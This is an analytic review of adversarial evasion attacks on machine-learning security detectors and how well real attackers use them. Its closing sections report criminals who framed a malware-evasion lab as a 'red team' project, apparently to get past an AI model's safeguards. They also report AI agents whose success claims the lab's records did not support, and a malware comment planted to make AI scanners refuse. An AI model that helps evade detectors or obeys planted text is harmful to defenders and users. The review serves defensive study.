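These results assume that the attacker can submit any number of files, sees a precise score each time, and faces a detector that does not adapt. The files also exploited just two flaws in old versions of a PDF reader. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a search that needs only labels, not scores. The search measures progress by how many changes it takes to flip the detector's decision and how many it takes to break the malicious behaviour. It also succeeded against both detectors on every file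 in the same set of 500.

### Detectors that watch a program run

Xu and colleagues recommended features that an attacker can't change without disrupting the malicious behaviour. One approach is to run a program in an isolated environment and classify the sequence of requests, or *calls*, that it makes to the operating system. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) tested whether such detectors are harder to evade.

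The same program can behave differently each time it runs, so a change that hides one recorded sequence of behaviour may fail on the next run. An attack that looks successful in feature space may therefore not work in practice. Digregorio and colleagues ran each program several times, then either planned the attack around the longest recording or optimised it against several recordings at once.

The attack can only add calls, since removing one could break the program. How suspicious a call looks can depend on its position, so the attack uses the gradient to choose both which call to add and where to add it. It needed 27 added calls on average.

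To measure success, they ran the altered programs again and gave the new recordings to the detector. Up to 99% evaded it. In 89% of cases, the altered program kept its original behaviour. The rest might be useless to an attacker.

Digregorio and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It covered two detectors, both *recurrent neural networks*, which read a sequence in order. In some tests the attacker knew the detector fully. In others the attacker knew only that the target classified sequences of calls, and used a surrogate. A defender might also weaken attacks of this type by filtering out calls that do no real work before classifying the rest, an objection Pierazzi and colleagues had raised to an earlier attack.

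### Choosing among the permitted changes

A high success rate can come from a clever attack or from a broad set of permitted changes, and many papers introduce both at once. In the Android study described earlier, McFadden and colleagues separated the two by giving their own attack and the earlier ones the same collection of code from harmless apps. Their attack, which learns a policy for choosing changes, had a relative success rate 20.9% to 39.2% higher than the earlier attacks.

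McFadden and colleagues also compared two ways of using a surrogate to attack the target. Applying a policy learned on the surrogate had a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than submitting finished apps that had evaded the surrogate. Much of the gain probably comes from the policy's ability to add more code and try again when the target blocks an app, since finished apps are submitted without further changes.

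The method assumes that the attacker knows in advance how each piece of code will change the features. Pierazzi and colleagues also relied on such estimates, but they checked the finished app against the detector. McFadden and colleagues did not rebuild the apps, so unexpected side effects could make the real success rate higher or lower.

They also used their learned attack to harden detectors through adversarial training. White-box versions of both this attack and the one by Pierazzi and colleagues then succeeded less than 17% of the time. Training on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues instead left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the learned attack. Both attacks chose from the same permitted changes, so a detector trained on the attack that chooses less effectively can still miss many of the evasions those changes allow.

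The protection weakened as the attacker gained code that the defender had not used in training. Retraining the detector on selected new apps restored the accuracy it had lost as apps changed over time, but made it easier to evade. A modified form of retraining kept both the accuracy and the robustness.

### When no evading version exists

*Phantomware* gives a formal argument that some malicious files may have no evading version at all. Let $\mathcal V(m)$ be the set of all versions of a malicious file $m$ that still work, and let $D$ be the detector. The evading versions are

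$$\mathcal E(m,D)=\{m'\in\mathcal V(m): D(m')=\text{harmless}\}$$

If the detector labels every working version harmful, no attack can succeed. The paper adds that even when the detector labels at least one working version harmless, no fixed number of search rounds guarantees that an attack will find one for every file and every detector.

The argument is correct but shows very little about real detectors, because it doesn't establish whether a useful detector can leave no evading versions under a realistic set of changes. A scanner that labels every file harmful also leaves none, but it would be useless.

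A defender can prove that a detector will resist evasion if the attacker's changes are restricted enough. If the attacker can only add features, no change will get a malicious file past a linear detector that already catches it, provided the detector has no negative weights. This guarantee no longer holds once the attacker can remove a feature, as Xu and colleagues did with PDFs. A proof is much harder to obtain when the attacker has more freedom, because a program can grow almost without limit and no general test can decide which versions still do the same thing.

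The paper's experiment ran 11 attacks on 285 malicious Windows files against a version of MalConv. Depending on the attack, between 3.5% and 99% of the files yielded no version that evaded the classifier. All 11 attacks failed on only 1.7% of the files, or about five. The failure of a single attack is therefore poor evidence that a file has no evading version.

Even those five files may have evading versions, because each attack stopped after a fixed number of rounds. But the experiment did not include running the altered files to confirm that they still worked. Some of the counted evasions may be broken programs, and if so, more than five of the originals had no working evasion among the versions tried.

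## How attacks on classical classifiers and deep networks compare

An attacker faces the same optimisation problem whether the target is a linear spam filter or a deep network. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write it as

$$\max_{x'}\;\ell(y,x',w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x_{\text{lb}}\le x'\le x_{\text{ub}}$$

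Here $\ell$ is the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on the true label $y$, so raising the loss pushes a harmful input toward the label "harmless". The total change can be at most $\varepsilon$, and $p$ sets how the researcher measures it. The last condition sets a minimum and maximum value for each feature, such as black and white for a pixel. If the attacker can only add features to an Android app, each feature's minimum is its current value.

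The differences lie in how the attacker solves the problem and which changes the attacker can make:

| Point of comparison | Classical classifiers | Deep networks | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problem | Lowest "harmful" score within a limit on changes | The same | No difference |
| Gradient | Linear and kernel models have one, tree ensembles have no useful one | Backpropagation gives one | Model |
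| Features | Engineers design them | The network forms its own, sometimes from designed features | Model |
| Inputs the attacker can change | Often a few, sometimes only by adding | Every pixel of an image, but only some bytes of a program | Domain |
| What limits the change | The spam or malware must still work | In image studies, people must not notice | Domain |
| Smallest evasion | Exact for linear models and many tree ensembles, approximate for curved kernel machines | Usually approximate | Model |

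### Separating the model from the domain

Most studies of deep networks use images, while most studies of classical classifiers use security data, so their published results differ in both model and domain. An attacker can change every pixel in an image of a handwritten digit but has to leave most of a program file alone, whether the classifier is a kernel machine or a deep network.

Image classifiers also tend to have more labels than security classifiers. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), an image altered to fool one network often fools another, but rarely gets the wrong label the attacker chose. A malware detector usually has two labels, so any error on a malicious file is the one the attacker wants. Image experiments that aim for a chosen label can therefore make transferring an attack between models look harder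 than it is in security.

Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on a humanoid robot's vision system that combined the two kinds of model. A deep network turned each picture into features, and support vector machines used those features to recognise 28 objects, such as cups and detergents. When the pixels were changed enough, a picture's features resembled those of the attacker's target object, although the picture looked nothing like that object to a person. Rejecting pictures with unusual features helped only against small changes. The weakness was in the features the network had learned, so replacing the support vector machines would not have fixed it.

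### Does a change have to be too small to notice?

Image researchers usually start with a random picture that the classifier labels correctly and allow only changes within a small distance of it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They then looked for real attackers who would have to follow them, and sorted the cases by what the attacker can submit:

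| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and security guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware |
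| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate obvious changes. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so the recipient has no original to compare it with. A less noticeable change would help many of these attackers, for example by delaying discovery, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attack would fail just because someone could see the change.

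They also argue that the usual distances poorly measure what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it counts as a large change because so many pixels take new values.

The limit also fits malware poorly. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start with a random malicious file and keep their changes small in the defender's feature space. They exempt some earlier security research from this criticism, including a spam study that gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changes.

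To show what the limit leaves out, they took the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits, and altered only the background of each image. The digits stayed readable, but the network had no resistance to the attack. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and it took a median of six queries to find a line that caused an error.

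A defence against small changes can help an attacker who makes no changes and submits different inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If such a defence raises a malware detector's miss rate from 1% to 3%, an attacker with a large supply of unrelated malicious files would need about 33 attempts on average instead of 100. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the error rate on unaltered inputs.

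Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the number of possible errors usually mattered less than how easily an attacker could find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He also wanted researchers to estimate how often attackers would be present and use that estimate to weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack. In his example, one hardened image classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

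### What tests with small changes can show

Researchers sometimes study small changes to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, rather than to model a real attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes this purpose from defending against actual adversaries. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, may want to know the worst case even if nobody is trying to cause a crash. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also lists worst-case testing as a legitimate purpose, and adds that the purpose should determine the test. A spam detector whose model attackers can't see needs a very different evaluation from a car's vision system.

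Making classifiers more robust to attack can also help when there is no attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that making image classifiers more robust to small adversarial changes also made them more robust to ordinary image corruption.

This is a good reason to run such tests, but "worst case" means the worst case within the limits the researcher has chosen. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this condition explicit, and adds that researchers can usually only estimate the worst case, using strong attacks.

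For a security detector, failing a small-change test is more informative than passing one. If small changes evade the detector, an attacker who can also make larger changes will evade it too, provided that a real file can contain the small changes. Larger changes may still evade a detector that passes the test.

Limiting the size of changes can also serve a security purpose when a program, rather than a person, monitors for them. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, attacked a neural network that classified Windows files from 2,381 features, while trying not to set off a monitor that detects shifts in the network's scores. In one test, each feature could move by at most 0.0005 standard deviations, and three of the six versions of the attack set off no alarm.

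Those three attacks can't have evaded the network very often, though. Acharya and Zhang compared the shares of altered and unaltered malware that fell below each possible score. The largest difference was at most 0.0183 for the attacks that raised no alarm, so those attacks can have raised the share of malware that the network labelled harmless by at most 1.8 percentage points. Larger changes led to more evasion but also shifted the scores more. The attacks changed only lists of features rather than working programs.

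### Attacks made for one model and used on another

A surrogate doesn't have to be the same kind of model as its target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits: a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. They altered test images to fool each model, then tested all the models on the altered images.

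Attacks on logistic regression transferred especially well. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images made to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree was the most vulnerable model, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the attack was designed to fool. The deep network was the most resistant, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. A vote among all five models still misclassified up to 44.14% of the altered images.

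The changes to the images made for the tree were about a tenth the size of the others on average, because Papernot and colleagues couldn't adjust that attack to match. These images therefore don't allow a fair test of how well attacks on trees transfer. The evidence that the tree itself is easy to fool is more reliable, because it also did badly on images made for the other models, which all had changes of similar size. But the experiment didn't include a forest or boosted trees, which may behave differently from a single tree.

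Papernot and colleagues also trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of the attacks on one logistic regression model fooled another. For deep networks, the rate was at least 49%. Attacks transferred less often between models of the other three kinds.

They then attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With a logistic regression surrogate trained using 800 queries, they got the Amazon model to misclassify 96.19% of altered inputs and the Google model 88.94%. These results are ten years old and come from general machine-learning services, so they can't be used to estimate the risk to a current malware scanner. But the results show that an attacker could succeed with a simple surrogate and no inside knowledge of the target model.

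### When an attack transfers

Demontis and colleagues worked out how much of an attack's effect should carry over to the target. Suppose the attacker moves an input a straight-line distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2\cos\theta$$

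where $\nabla_x\ell$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. An attacker who knows the target can raise its loss by 2.5. An attacker using a surrogate whose gradient points along (4, 3) can raise it by 2.4, because the cosine between the two gradients is 0.96. If the surrogate's gradient points only along the first feature, the cosine is 0.6 and the loss rises by 1.5.

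The length of the target's gradient limits the damage any surrogate can cause, and the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's determines how much of that damage a particular surrogate can cause. Transfer also depends on the surrogate's stability. If its loss would change a lot after training on another sample of the same data, the attack may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

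To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained a more flexible and a less flexible version of each kind of model, mostly by varying *regularisation*, the part of training that discourages complicated solutions. One experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images to train the target and a different 5,900 to train the surrogate. The other used the Drebin collection of Android apps. There the attacker could add up to 30 features to each malicious app, and the detectors had a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

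When the attacker knew the target, the more flexible version of every kind of model tested was easier to evade. The reported significance levels imply that this was true in all ten repeats, for both digits and apps. When the attacker used a surrogate, less flexible surrogates worked better on average, in all ten repeats for digits and at least nine for apps. Attacks built with surrogates trained on 1,180 images, a fifth of the available digits, caused similar error rates in the target. The attacker made no queries in any of these tests.

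Attackers who rely on transfer also have a reason to change an input by more than the minimum needed to fool the surrogate. The target may still correctly classify an input that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that the surrogate would mislabel with high confidence, since these are more likely to fool a different model.

They used photographs of faces only to test poisoning attacks, with 300 training images per experiment. More flexible models were again generally more vulnerable. But flexible and simple surrogates did not differ significantly, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.75, perhaps because the training sets were so small. For poisoning digit classifiers, the best surrogate was usually about as flexible as the target, so the evidence that simple surrogates work better comes mainly from evasion attacks.

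### Two malware detectors trained on the same files

Comparing classical and deep malware detectors is fairer when both are trained on the same files and attacked in the same way. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) did this in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* with about two million Windows programs. Their classical classifier looked for a million short byte sequences, called *n-grams*, and the deep network was MalConv.

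In one test, researchers took 1,000 malicious files and made up to ten random changes to each file that a detector had caught. The changes, such as adding unused material or renaming part of the file, were meant to leave the program's behaviour intact. In another test, they *packed* files with a common tool that keeps a program compressed until it runs. Developers may also pack harmless software to make downloads faster or protect the code.

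| Test | N-gram model | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware detected | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Unaltered harmless files wrongly flagged | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Malicious files that evaded after random changes | 3 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Packed malware detected | 95.0% | 92.2% |
| Packed harmless files wrongly flagged | 25.2% | 31.9% |

The n-gram model did somewhat better in every row, but both models were hard to evade with random changes, and both flagged far more harmless files once those files were packed. Fleshman and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the training data, in which most packed files were malicious.

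They also replaced up to two kilobytes of each malicious file, using the n-gram model's scores to find the most important part. Only 0.13% of the files then evaded the n-gram model, and the replacement had almost no effect on MalConv. It may have broken some of the programs, but the results suggest that both models relied on evidence from many parts of a file.

Neither the n-gram model nor MalConv could reliably detect malicious code hidden in harmless programs by a tool that reuses instructions already there. The n-gram model's detection rate was only 0.4 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate on the original programs, and MalConv's was 1.2 points higher. Yet an n-gram model trained on examples of this technique recognised it with 97.6% accuracy. The main problem was a lack of training examples, which switching to a different kind of model would not have fixed.

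These results make both detectors look safer than they would be in practice. Their false-positive rates of 8% to 9% are far too high for most malware scanning, and raising the thresholds to reduce false positives would probably make evasion easier. Fleshman and colleagues also left out attacks that use a model's gradient, like the one Kolosnjaji and colleagues used successfully against their own copy of MalConv.

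The choice of features may matter more than whether the classifier is classical or a deep network. Fleshman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar random changes got 13% of malware past a model that used designed features, including values from the file header. A learned strategy for choosing the changes raised the rate only to 16%. The studies used different files and thresholds, so the difference isn't conclusive. Still, a model that relies on header values is an obvious target for an attacker who can edit the header.

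### Which models are safer?

Deep networks are not uniquely fragile. In the digit experiment by Papernot and colleagues, the deep network resisted transferred attacks better than any other model. In the white-box tests by Demontis and colleagues, nonlinear models, including neural networks, tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones on both digits and Android apps. The neural networks in those tests were small, with two hidden layers of 50 units for digits, so the result may not extend to larger ones.

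Unusually small changes can fool deep networks. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the large gradients of models with many inputs and little regularisation. The size of the change matters much less for malware than for pictures.

Good evidence that simpler models are safer comes only from comparing versions of the same kind of model. When Demontis and colleagues attacked models directly, stronger regularisation made every model harder to evade, but linear models tended to be more vulnerable than more complex, nonlinear ones. A larger gradient does not make one kind of model less safe than another either. In the digit test, the flexible version of logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to evade. Simplifying a model too much also makes it miss ordinary malware.

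The early hope that curved decision boundaries would be safer rested partly on a weak test. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov credited the robustness of their radial-basis PDF detector to its "nonlinear transformation". Biggio and Roli quote this explanation and reject it, because the attack in that test suited linear classifiers and was too simple for one with a curved boundary.

Models without a useful gradient aren't reliably safer either. On digit images, attacks made for most other models also fooled random forests, even when the changes were small. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that tested whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed that tree's prediction. Training often places thresholds close to black or white when a pixel is nearly always black or nearly always white in each class.

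Random forests were much more robust in the Android test. Demontis and colleagues explain that the attack added only a few features, so it was unlikely to affect every tree. But they attacked the forests only with apps altered to evade other models. An attack aimed at the trees, like the exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues used on digits, might work better against the Android forests.

Gilmer and colleagues warn that *hardness inversion*, in which a model appears more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one, is a sign of an incomplete test. Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing experiment has a similar pattern, in which random search was far more effective against their boosted trees than a gradient-estimating attack that used more queries.

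## What attackers do against deployed detectors

Most published evasion attacks come from researchers, who can pick a target they understand and spend weeks on it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that criminals usually rely on simpler tactics. The idea came from a 2022 seminar where several attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

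Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example or a gradient calculation. They then studied a phishing detector, a spam detector and a contest.

### Phishing pages that troubled a commercial detector

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a deep-learning phishing detector it had in use. In July 2022 alone, 9,000 samples scored so close to the detector's threshold that human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers attributed most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted.

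Two researchers then examined 100 of the remaining phishing pages and tried to infer what had confused the detector. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the results. The most common explanations were an unusual style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). The counts for all eleven explanations total 147, so some pages had more than one. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and the tricks require no knowledge of the model.

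This is good evidence that simple tricks can cause problems for a modern deep network, but much weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients, because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page that the detector labelled harmless with high confidence would not have reached the experts, and attacks built on a surrogate model often aim for that kind of error.

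The explanations are also guesses. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which used the same 100 pages, points out that only the attackers could confirm them. A blurred logo may be a deliberate disguise or a poor copy. According to PromptRiskDB, other components of the detection system succeeded where the visual model failed, so the pages may not have evaded the system as a whole.

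*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), a larger study with similar findings, examined 6,000 detection failures by hand. It found that both simple and calculated changes could seriously weaken detectors that identify a brand by its logo.

### Getting past a whole system

Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Each layer mixes machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach.

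Layered spam filters protect better when the layers make different mistakes. If each of four layers independently misses 20% of the spam that reaches it, only 0.16% gets through all four. But if the same change fools every layer, they all miss the same 20%, and all of it gets through. Testing evasion against a single model doesn't show which case applies.

Facebook's system also gives spammers little to learn from, because its verdict depends on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately. A spammer may not know which action triggered the verdict, or whether a model was involved at all. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" to the attacker. They report that only a small portion of malicious actions get through, and only with enormous effort. One of them works at Meta, Facebook's owner, and they give no rates that an outsider could check.

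Attackers can also look for weaknesses outside the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concluded that adversarial examples are only one way to attack deployed systems.

### A contest that counted queries

The third case is a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes the rules. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the source code without changing how the pages looked in a browser. They earned a point each time one of seven models gave a page a phishing probability below 0.1, for a maximum of 70 points. Ties went to the team with fewer queries. Submitting a full solution took 70 queries, even without practice attempts.

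The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. Among the top four teams, the winner submitted its solution last and the third-placed team submitted first. Using fewer queries apparently took more time, so a phisher who wants to launch a campaign quickly might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

Researchers rarely measure how much money or human work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work. Of the 88 papers, 78 dealt only with deep learning, although systems like Facebook's use several kinds of model.

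Skilled contestants were able to evade phishing models without using gradients. Criminals may behave differently, because the contest's scoring rule rewarded contestants for making fewer queries.

### How much access outsiders have

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what their organisations let outsiders see and do (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). The most common answer, from 32.8%, was that outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% said outsiders had no access to the data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to rely on transferring attacks developed against another model.

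A white-box evasion attack needs access to the model and the ability to submit inputs. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both, while 34.6% let them submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that organisations allow with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
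|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but organisations tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Even a low limit may not be enough, since the Android attack by McFadden and colleagues averaged fewer than ten queries per app.

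The survey is a better guide to AI in general than to security products, since only 13.7% of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They asked only about access that companies grant openly, and acknowledge that attackers may have more. For example, an antivirus company may refuse to answer queries from strangers but sell its scanner to anyone who wants to test files on it.

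Attackers have less access to intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on them are impractical because outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the systems aren't built to answer queries, and an attacker can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. It considers the most practical attacks to be simple blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. This argument supports the paper's own proposal, a way to avoid expensive defences. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that earlier reviews overlooked how often modern models change.

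### Does a company need a robust model?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies don't yet need robust models, which it defines as models that an adversary can't easily subvert. It compares the cost of a robust model with that of an ordinary one.

Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume the worst about the ordinary model, that every attack on it succeeds. The robust model is less accurate by $z$, but it makes no more errors on attacks than on anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

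$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=\big(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the expected cost per input of the ordinary model, and the right side is that of the robust one. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is $pA$. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Many hardened models in published tests lose more accuracy than this allows. Raff and colleagues also estimate that a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train.

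The answer changes if a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary error. If it costs ten times as much, the company in the example could accept a loss of 8.7 percentage points and still be better off. Raff and colleagues recognise this and mention fraudulent loans. A lender may recover money from an honest borrower who should not have got a loan, but not from a criminal who has moved it abroad.

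The formula also has a more serious problem, which is that it treats $p$, the share of attacks, as fixed. Attackers repeat what works, so $p$ depends on how well the model resists them. If $p$ rose from 1% to 10% after someone found a reliable evasion, the acceptable loss at equal costs would rise from 0.95 to 9.5 percentage points. A company that sees few attacks today can't assume the number will stay low. The formula also gives a false positive the same cost as an ordinary false negative, which rarely holds in security.

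The article's conclusion is narrower than its title. Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical for the average company because anyone with that much access would have easier ways to do harm. They consider evasion with partial or minimal knowledge realistic, and say a robust model would be an important defence against it. They say robustness helps most when a data theft has exposed the model or when a company ships the model to users who can reverse-engineer it.

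### The Cylance disclosure

Antivirus software fits the second situation. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they could alter malware so that Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network, would accept it. SecurityWeek reported that they claimed a success rate of over 83% on 384 malicious files. The researchers withheld some details to prevent abuse but went public without giving Cylance time to fix the problem.

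BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's parent company, denied that this was a universal bypass, saying that it worked against one anti-malware component of the product and only in certain circumstances. But CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, reports that the method succeeded about half the time in Cylance's own tests. Even at that rate, the warning says, an attacker would need little effort and would not have to rewrite the malware.

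BlackBerry responded by adding checks for tampering, changing the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The second change has the same aim as the weight limits in the secure SVM.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features would almost certainly still give attackers ways to evade the product. In September 2019, BlackBerry announced that SE Labs, a testing company, had altered common malware using the original method and some others, and that the updated product had caught every version. This test is evidence that the fix worked, though it can't rule out methods that the testers didn't try.

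Skylight's researchers often succeeded in attacking a product in use, but they were not criminals. Raff and colleagues count this among the cases where attackers had a clear reason and the ability to use a method but may never have done so. They call the attack a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek had measured 14 years earlier. They also make an exception for this case in their argument, because home users could buy the product, which meant anyone could study it, and a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

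### Why successful evasions are hard to count

When a detector labels a malicious file harmless, it raises no alarm. The defender may discover the mistake later, from the damage or another security product, or may never discover it. Even after examining the file, an investigator usually can't tell whether the attacker used a gradient, tried many versions or got lucky. The same is true of the malicious files in EMBER2024 that antivirus products missed at first.

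Suppose criminals had carried out 50 gradient-based evasions, and investigators had a 2% chance of recognising and reporting each one. The probability that there would be no reports at all is

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

An empty database would be unsurprising if investigators could recognise very few such attacks. If they could recognise half, 50 attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one report. Nobody has measured the real recognition rate, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way.

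Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests about whether real attackers compute gradients. Their answer is "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for research into how investigators could recognise adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks on their systems.

Simple tactics probably dominate. The effort that sophisticated attacks require is a stronger reason to think so than the lack of reports about them. An attacker has no reason to use a sophisticated method while an easier one still works, and the phishing pages suggest that easier ones do. Simple tactics might not continue to dominate if defenders learned to stop them or if sophisticated attacks became easier.

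An attacker can also search systematically without a gradient. Nasr and colleagues, whose Gmail study was research and not a criminal attack, note that an attacker could follow much the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best. Criminals may therefore be able to exploit a detector's weakness to gradient-based changes without calculating gradients themselves.

### A ransomware group's test laboratory

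Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that the expensive part for a criminal business, rather than computing an adversarial example, is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious mark in common. In June 2026, the security company Sophos reported that criminals were using AI to help with that kind of tool-building.

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a laboratory where attackers tested malware against *endpoint detection and response* products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These products monitor computers for suspicious activity and help defenders respond. The attackers used AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a series of tasks. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others, which ran tests, wrote documentation and maintained the laboratory.

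Sophos found that the AI mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments, while humans reviewed the results and decided on the next round. The attackers described the project as a "red team" framework, meaning a tool for authorised security tests. Sophos thinks they probably did this to get around the AI model's safeguards.

The attackers' intent is clearer here than in the phishing study, where researchers had to guess it from screenshots. Sophos connected the laboratory to known ransomware and data theft. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, says in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the group is active and affects organisations worldwide. Sophos has not named the group because investigations are continuing.

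It is much less clear how well the tools worked. The attackers built nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. The agents reported a high failure rate at first and almost universal success after several rounds of changes, but Sophos found that the laboratory's recorded output did not necessarily support this. Pilling told Help Net Security that hallucination, in which a language model presents something false as fact, probably played a part, but that Sophos lacked the data to explain the whole difference. The reported success rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how many attacks would get past these products.

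The group targeted complete products, and Sophos doesn't describe an attack on any particular machine-learning model or any use of gradients. The group worked by trial and error, which fits the view that real attackers guess, but it was systematic and used AI agents to help it work through dozens of techniques. It tested them against the products in its own laboratory, where limits on public queries would not have restrained it.

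Sophos found the laboratory because a computer in a customer's account set off alerts. A more careful group, or one whose tools worked better, might not have set off any.

### Text aimed at an AI analyst

Some attackers now prepare for language models that inspect code. In August 2026, the security company ESET reported that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used a malicious script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment containing a request that language models are trained to refuse, apparently so that an AI scanner would stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker.

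The comment is strong evidence of intent, since it has no other plausible purpose. ESET concludes that the group was allowing for an AI system in the target's defences, much as it had checked for ordinary analysis tools in other recent attacks. But adding a comment takes very little effort, so an attacker might do it without expecting it to work often. ESET doesn't claim that the comment stopped any scanner, and Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* likewise describes only an attempt.

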